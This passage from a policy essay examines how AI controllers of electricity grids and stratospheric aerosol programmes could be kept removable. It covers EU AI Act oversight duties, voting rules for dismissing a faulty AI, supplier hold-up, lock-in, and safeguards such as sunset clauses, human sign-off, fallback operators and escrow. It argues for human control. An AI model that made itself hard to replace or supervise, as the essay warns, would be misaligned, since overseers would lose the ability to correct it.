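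The panel did not identify AI as a cause. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control rather than renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Changing the fixed setting at wind and solar plants would let them help control voltage, and the technology for this already exists.

### Restarting a grid

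Most power stations need electricity for pumps and control equipment before they can start. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, a process called a black start. Each supplies a small area, and operators gradually join these areas together. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still working.

Spain used both methods, with help from France and Morocco. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to supply those regions from their neighbours. Portugal began with two power stations and reconnected to Spain at 18:36. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand.

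Some of the delays came from equipment and skills that people rarely used. Phone systems failed at local distributors and power stations, some black-start units were hard to start, and solar plants that nobody could control disturbed the small grids. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, as well as phones that work for 24 hours without the public network.

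Operators can restart a grid in hours only if the equipment survives. If a severe solar storm destroyed transformers, they might have to wait months for new ones. Water supplies and hospitals would fail long before then, so even a grid failure can do permanent harm.

### Seconds for a grid, months for aerosols

| | Electricity grid | Stratospheric aerosol injection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to replace a failed controller | Seconds | About a year if the particles mask 1°C, or four to five months if they mask 3°C |
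| Can people take over by hand in time? | Not for the fastest controls | Yes, if they have kept the skills and equipment |
| How soon a fault becomes obvious | Often within seconds, although an alarm can fail silently | Possibly years from the weather, sooner from particle measurements |
| Recovery if nobody takes over in time | Usually hours or days | Restarting stops further warming, but some damage could last decades or longer |

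A handover has to finish within the buffer period. On a grid, that period is too short for a person to take over, so the replacement must already be running when the main controller fails. This is why the automatic controllers at power stations are valuable. Each measures the frequency independently, so many can keep working if the central computer fails. An AI that scheduled the power stations would be much easier to remove from a grid with these controllers than from one where every battery needed instructions from the AI.

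Aerosol operators have time to do by hand what a grid must do automatically, but they would be unwise to rely on that extra time. A grid failure is obvious, and the public demands repairs at once. If an aerosol programme stopped, there would be no such outcry in the first weeks, and a government busy with another crisis could put off the restart. A late restart would not undo all the harm to wildlife and the oceans.

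Grid operators also learn from failures small enough to survive, but experience does not always lead to repairs in time. According to POWER Magazine, the Iberian blackout had causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. An aerosol programme would have far fewer chances to learn. Practice handovers during the pilot phase would be the nearest equivalent to a black-start test.

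An electricity grid and an aerosol programme could also fail together, because the programme would need electricity for its factories and airfields. The programme would lose only about 0.2% of its particles in a 16-hour blackout like Spain's, but a grid failure lasting months could use up the buffer period.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document how it works and make it keep automatic logs. The company must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

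The people overseeing the system must understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. A grid company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt unless their developers later change the design significantly. Grid companies often keep control software for many years, so some AI systems could remain exempt for a long time.

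Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. The 2024 Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. By that description, an AI that warned of overloaded lines would count as a safety component, but one that ran the power stations might not, even though the grid would depend on it more. The Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, so the AI running the power stations could still count.

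The EU AI Act's most useful requirement for preventing dependence is that people must be able to stop an AI system safely. A grid always needs some control to be safe, so simpler controllers would have to take over as soon as someone stopped the AI. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it sets no maximum handover time and does not require staff to practise running the grid without AI. Its entry on critical infrastructure also omits climate interventions, so an AI that chose aerosol injection rates would fall outside that entry.

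## Who could order a withdrawal, and would a moratorium help?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, but no law specifies who could give that order in a climate programme. Someone would need the authority to remove the AI, and someone, perhaps a different person, would need the authority to end the cooling. Who would hold these powers depends on who runs the programme.

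### Who could run a programme at all

Many governments could afford to start stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Gernot Wagner's book *Geoengineering* (2021) estimates that the early years would cost single-digit billions of dollars a year. About 35 countries have military budgets of at least $5 billion, so Wagner considers SAI within reach of dozens of states.

Aircraft are harder to obtain than money. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which they think is too fast to be sensible. The programme might need several hundred high-altitude aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist. Only ten countries have companies able to develop them: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

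Of these, Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, which fits the Salata Institute's doubts about rogue players. The others depend too heavily on one or both of them. India's drug industry, for example, imports many of its active ingredients from China, which could cut off the supply with little harm to itself.

The two estimates differ partly because Wagner estimated the cost of a small early programme. Horton and colleagues estimate that a large one would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Major economies could still afford that, so the need for special aircraft and the power of the United States and China would do more than money to limit who could run one.

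### One state, a coalition or a company

| Operator | Who could dismiss the AI | Who could end the cooling | If somebody refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its government | Its government, or other states by pressure or force | Its legislature could ground the fleet |
| Several states with separate fleets | Each government, for its own fleet | All of them together | The others pay more, or the cooling shrinks |
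| Several states with one joint operator | The members, by whatever vote their treaty requires | The members, by vote | The operator has to cut flights or find new money |
| A company under contract | The customer if the contract allows it, the company, or the company's home government | The customer, unless another state takes over | The company may stop flying |

A state that ran its own programme could stop using the AI in a day, but foreigners harmed by the AI's decisions could not make it do so. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* predicts that if other states had not agreed to a programme, they would respond with sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. These are crude ways to get the AI replaced, since a strike on the airfields might stop the cooling without affecting the AI.

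A Cold War dispute suggests that outsiders might get little say. In the early 1960s the US Air Force sponsored Project West Ford, which put millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union proposed that other states should be able to veto such experiments, and the United States refused. According to Horton and colleagues, the compromise in the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to consult one another but gives none of them a veto, and no state has ever formally invoked it. A country that blamed an AI controller for a drought might similarly have a right to consultation but no veto.

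The operator's motives also affect who could order a withdrawal. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* argues that planners should prepare for programmes that states or companies start for national security or commercial advantage. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that some people in American policy debates already describe the ability to modify the climate as a matter of national security. A government that thought this way would probably keep its controller secret, and its legislature might know too little about the AI to demand its removal.

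A coalition could give each member its own fleet or set up one joint operator. With separate fleets, a member couldn't end the cooling alone if the others had aircraft to spare, but it also couldn't remove a faulty AI from a neighbour's fleet. Tagged particles would show which state had stopped injecting, but not why. Yahav and colleagues say the tags would help the other states tell a mechanical failure from a deliberate withdrawal, but those states would still need flight records or inspectors, because the particles would be missing in either case.

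The members of a joint operator have to check that it follows their instructions, and the operator has to check that its AI follows the operator's. Joint control also makes the voting rule very important. Suppose 12 states run a programme together, the AI develops a fault, and each state has a 90% chance of voting to remove it. Removal succeeds 28% of the time if it requires all 12 votes, and more than 99% of the time if it requires eight. These figures assume that votes are independent, which real votes are not, and a state whose rainfall the AI happened to protect might vote against removal every time.

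A low voting threshold would also make it easier to dismiss an AI that was working properly, perhaps after a few hot summers. That mistake would do little harm if a fallback were ready, but ending the cooling too quickly could cause a termination shock. The treaty could therefore let a simple majority replace the AI but require much broader support, and a slow phase-out, to end the cooling.

A coalition should also expect to lose members over 50 years. The Open Skies Treaty, which let rival states fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, lost the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Yahav and colleagues attribute this largely to wider political disputes rather than to defects in the inspections. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had stronger incentives for membership. It restricted trade with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay to phase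 out the chemicals. A cooling coalition could use similar incentives to keep its members paying.

A government that hired a company could dismiss the AI only if the contract allowed it. The government's bargaining position would weaken as the cooling grew. Suppose the particles were masking 3°C of warming, which gives a buffer period of four to five months. If the government needed a year to find another operator, the company could demand almost any price below the cost of a termination shock when the contract came up for renewal. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The government's best protection would be a second operator that could start within the buffer period.

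The company would also answer to its home government. Horton and colleagues point out that aerospace firms rely so heavily on government customers that they would not take part in anything their own state opposed. Software suppliers can be in the same position, as the American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models showed. A foreign customer could lose its controller, its aircraft or both because of a decision it had no say in.

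### How a programme gathers defenders

Lock-in is a state in which leaving an arrangement is possible but so difficult that nobody does it. PreventionWeb describes two habits of mind that could cause lock-in once SRM had begun. People tend to prefer whatever already exists, and each generation forgets what the environment was like before. After 40 years of cooling, most voters would not remember a sky without added particles.

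Financial interests could form even before the first flight. *The Geoengineering Put* models how the expectation of SRM affects share prices. In its main scenario, fossil fuel companies are already worth 6.5% more than they would be if SRM were impossible, because investors expect less climate damage and lower carbon taxes. The effect later reverses, because a sudden stop would do more damage as the particles mask more warming, and the same shares become risky to hold. Their owners would then have a strong reason to lobby for the cooling to continue.

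Those investors would want reliable cooling, which a faulty controller would threaten, so they would not necessarily defend the AI. The AI's supplier, however, would lose money if the programme switched to a published formula. It might try to persuade the public that removing its product meant stopping the cooling, even if a replacement was ready.

Patents would strengthen the supplier's position. If one company held the rights to both the particles and the software, a government that dismissed it might also have to switch to sulphates. Sulphate droplets behave differently in the stratosphere, so the new operators would have to retune the feedback formula while still learning to run the fleet. Patents usually last 20 years, less than half the life of a 50-year programme, but a company can keep patenting improvements.

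Officials would also worry about blame. If a minister ended the cooling, the warming would come within a few years and everyone would know who had ordered it to end. The harm from continuing the cooling would build up slowly, and experts would dispute its cause. A minister with two years left in office would be tempted to leave the decision to someone else.

Some scholars think lock-in could begin much earlier, with research. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, argues that SRM research has already reached a stage where lock-in could begin, and that letting it run unchecked would recklessly endanger future people. McKinnon does not conclude that all research must stop, but argues that its governance should include ways to detect, slow or stop lock-in, and that without them the research cannot be defended as a precaution against climate change. In 2014 Rose Cairns reviewed historical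 and sociological work on technologies that became hard to abandon, and warned that the way experts frame geoengineering could narrow the options before anyone builds anything. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), which is critical of SRM, reports that funding rose dramatically between 2020 and 2025 and that political actors can use outdoor experiments to build support.

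Little in the record so far suggests that research inevitably leads to use. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review for the European Commission, notes that most planned outdoor experiments met opposition, and that researchers then postponed or cancelled them or the authorities refused permission. Research can also make people more reluctant to use SRM, or show that a method does not work. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, complain that opponents frame the danger in a way that no evidence could refute. Their complaint has some merit, but the cancelled experiments may show only that the opponents were effective, and they provide little evidence about a working programme with thousands of employees.

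Lock-in is much more plausible after deployment, because the physical need for cooling would reinforce the political interests. Parker and Irvine hoped that fairly simple policies, such as spare fleets, would keep the risk of a termination shock low. McKinnon replies in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that this requires "heroically optimistic" assumptions about cooperation and trust between states, and that planning should begin with the worst cases.

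A planned exit could also take longer than governments expect. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents four scenarios for 2036, drawing on more than 250 participants and a separate panel of 22 experts. It finds that any defensible use of SAI needs faster emissions cuts and a credible way out. *The Geoengineering Put* shows why even a breakthrough in carbon removal may not provide that way out. Suppose the world had to lower carbon dioxide by 50 parts per million, or about 390 billion tons, before it could end the cooling. If it removed 20 billion tons a year and still emitted 10 billion, this would take 39 years, ignoring what forests and seas absorb. Cheap removal lowers the price of carbon, which encourages people to emit more. If emissions rose to 15 billion tons a year, the reduction would take 78 years.

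### Opaque decisions and agreed rules

An AI whose reasoning nobody can follow could be hard to remove, because critics would struggle to prove that it had made a mistake. A government could also answer complaints about a failed monsoon by saying that the system had weighed every region's interests, so no minister would have to defend the choice personally.

Opacity could have the opposite effect if people distrusted the AI from the start, though nobody has tested this for a climate programme. Much would probably depend on who had the burden of proof. Opacity would protect the AI if critics had to prove it was at fault, but would count against it if the operator had to prove it was sound.

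A coalition could agree in advance on rules for replacing the AI automatically, so that no minister would have to take the blame for ordering the change. The rules could use the forcing limits that Yahav and colleagues propose. For example, if the measured forcing differed from the plan by more than 10% for three months, the fallback would replace the AI unless the members voted to keep it.

Such rules can also protect a bad controller, because an AI can disrupt a region's rainfall without breaching the forcing limits, and the operator could then cite the AI's perfect compliance record. The members should therefore keep the right to remove the AI by vote without proving fault.

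### What the existing bans cover

Several bodies have adopted or proposed restrictions on SRM. They differ greatly in legal force.

| Measure | What it restricts | Legal force and status |
|---|---|---|
| ENMOD treaty, 1976 | Hostile use of environmental modification | Binding on its members; permits peaceful use |
| Convention on Biological Diversity decision, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Not binding; still stands |
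| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | Placing matter in the sea for marine geoengineering | Not in force as of 2024 |
| Proposed Non-Use Agreement, 2022 | Public funding, outdoor experiments, patents, deployment and support in international institutions | None; a campaign's proposal |
| African environment ministers, 2023 | Any use of SRM | A political position, which they repeated in 2025 |
| European Commission's scientific advisers, 2024 | Use of SRM in the EU | Advice that the Commission need not follow |
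| Tennessee (2024), Florida and Louisiana (2025) | Releases within the state | Binding state law |

The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, often called a moratorium, only invites governments to consider guidance. The guidance advises them not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until the science can justify it and they have properly weighed the risks, with an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. Parson and Keith call the decision a nonbinding statement of concern. The United States, one of the two countries best able to deploy SAI, has never joined the convention.

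The two other treaties have large gaps. The London Protocol amendment names only ocean fertilisation, which aims to remove carbon dioxide, although the protocol's members suggested extending it to marine cloud brightening (MCB) in a 2022 statement. ENMOD, which followed American use of defoliants and cloud seeding in Vietnam, prohibits states from using environmental modification as a weapon, so it would probably not apply if a controller caused an unintended drought.

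The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement goes furthest. It would have governments deny the technology public money and patents, ban outdoor experiments, never deploy it, and oppose it in international bodies. The academics behind the campaign argued in a January 2022 open letter that the world's institutions cannot govern planetary SRM fairly or effectively. No group of states has turned the proposal into a treaty, but *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* (2026) finds that a global language of "non-use" is gradually becoming normal.

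Africa's environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in August 2023. A UN human rights advisory committee recommended a ban on development that year, and Mexico announced that it would prohibit experiments. Germany's environment agency supported a non-use agreement in 2025, as *The Geoengineering Put* records. At the UN Environment Assembly, however, governments could not agree even on how to study SRM and failed to adopt resolutions on it in 2019 and 2024.

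The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors took a narrower position in December 2024. It recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using SRM to offset warming, but it accepted responsible research and wanted the evidence reviewed every five to ten years. SAPEA supplied the evidence for this advice. Its working group was divided, and some of its members do the research that other experts want governments to prohibit.

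Many American state legislatures considered restrictions between 2024 and 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Florida's law makes a violation a felony with a possible prison sentence. Such laws would do little to stop a global programme, because aircraft could take off elsewhere and stratospheric winds would still carry the particles over Florida.

None of these measures sets rules for automated control. A complete ban would prevent an AI-run programme along with every other kind. But if a government ignored or later repealed the ban, these measures would not require a human decision-maker, a fallback or access to the software.

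### Would a ban remove the danger?

If it held, a ban on masking warming would prevent anyone from becoming dependent on an AI that does the masking. It would also avoid the need to design institutions that could supervise a controller for longer than most governments last.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that such a ban can work. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and nearly a hundred other countries had signed by the time it took effect. France and China refused to join, but France moved its tests underground from 1974 and China from 1980. Horton and colleagues attribute the ban's success to superpower agreement, public pressure and many countries' ability to detect tests by sampling the air. They also find that the United States secretly helped France learn to test underground and may have helped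 China.

A ban on SAI would need the same backing from the United States and China, and at least one of them would have to police it. It would also have to offer countries a substitute for SAI. France could give up atmospheric tests because it had another way to test its weapons. A country suffering deadly heat would have no substitute unless richer states paid for cooling, water and flood defences. *The Geoengineering Put* warns that sanctions may not deter a government facing millions of deaths.

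Parson and Keith think blanket opposition may already have raised the risk of "uninformed, unilateral, or hasty use" by holding back research and practical rules. Keith has long argued for more SRM research. Their claim is also about as hard to test as the lock-in argument they criticise, since no country has deployed SRM, with or without a ban.

A serious worry is that breaking a moratorium could leave a government dependent on AI. Suppose governments obeyed a strict ban for 20 years and then a run of disastrous heatwaves persuaded one of them to break it. That government would have no trained staff, no tested fallback and no independent record of how particles behave in the stratosphere. It would probably buy a complete system from whoever had one, including an AI controller to do the jobs its civil servants had no time to learn, so the programme would depend on its AI from the first day.

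A ban on using SRM does not have to cause this, because governments can prohibit deployment and still prepare for it to go wrong. The EU's advisers favoured that combination, as did the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent international panel that reported in 2023. The Non-Use Agreement would allow less preparation. It would end public funding for developing the technology and forbid outdoor tests, so private companies could end up with most of the remaining expertise. Its supporters could answer that companies would lose interest if they could not patent or sell anything.

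Supporters and opponents of a ban both need independent monitoring and their own experts. The Centre for Future Generations points out that such monitoring is useful whatever position a country takes on SAI. The instruments that would detect a secret programme could also show whether an AI was following its instructions. The centre adds that states without their own experts would negotiate from a weaker position, even if they only wanted to prevent deployment.

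Economic modelling also leaves open whether a moratorium would help. In its main scenario, *The Geoengineering Put* finds that people are better off with SRM than without it, even with a 0.5% chance each year that the cooling stops for good. At that rate, a 50-year programme has a 22% chance of ending in a termination shock. If every fleet used the same AI and this doubled the annual risk, the chance would rise to 39%. The paper finds that SRM can leave people worse off if the annual risk is very high and a stop does great damage early on. Its case against a ban therefore depends partly on how well operators guard against a failure that would affect all their fleets.

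### Rules for the AI itself

Rules for the controller would be useful even if governments adopt a moratorium, because any moratorium might end. The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, but it shows that the two countries best able to deploy SAI can agree not to let machines make one kind of decision.

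Human authorisation would be easier to arrange for SAI than for nuclear weapons, since officials would have days to decide instead of minutes. Approving one schedule a month for 50 years would take only 600 signatures. The default would have to be different, because withholding a nuclear launch is safe but stopping injections is not. If nobody signs a new injection schedule, the crews should keep flying the last one that a person approved.

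Requiring an official's signature is a weak check if the official always signs. The official would have a real choice if the parallel human team also submitted its schedule. The AI could make small adjustments within agreed limits, but only people should be able to change the temperature targets or order the fleet to stop. MCB involves too many daily decisions for officials to sign off on each one, so they would have to approve the spraying rules and check samples of the results.

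A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. If it covered the cooling itself, a parliament that missed the deadline could cause a termination shock. A clause covering only the AI would be useful. The AI's mandate might run for five years, after which the fallback would take over unless the members voted to renew. Inaction would then remove the AI instead of keeping it, and its supporters would have to make their case at each renewal. The staff would also have a fixed date by which the fallback must work.

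The programme should name a successor operator before it begins. The successor would need trained staff, the legal right to use the airfields, its own keys to the flight systems and practice at taking over. Large construction contracts often include step-in rights, which let a customer or lender replace a failing contractor, and a cooling contract could include them too. A large programme would have few candidates, because the successor would need aircraft that only ten countries are likely to be able to build, and it should not depend on the same AI or home government as the first operator.

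Companies that buy critical software sometimes use escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails. Running a learned controller takes more than the source code, so the deposit should also include the trained network, the emulator and data used to train it, and a full record of past injections, which engineers need to start the feedback formula at the right value. The contract should also let the customer keep using the patented technology after dismissing the supplier.

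Where the deposit is held matters too, because export controls could block its release. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to rely on a controller whose only spare copy was in the other country, so a coalition that included both would need a full copy in each.

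A customer could enforce all these rules through a contract, and a coalition could write them into its treaty. If the United States or China ran a programme alone, only its own laws and courts could make it follow the rules, and a government that considered the cooling a matter of national security could exempt itself.
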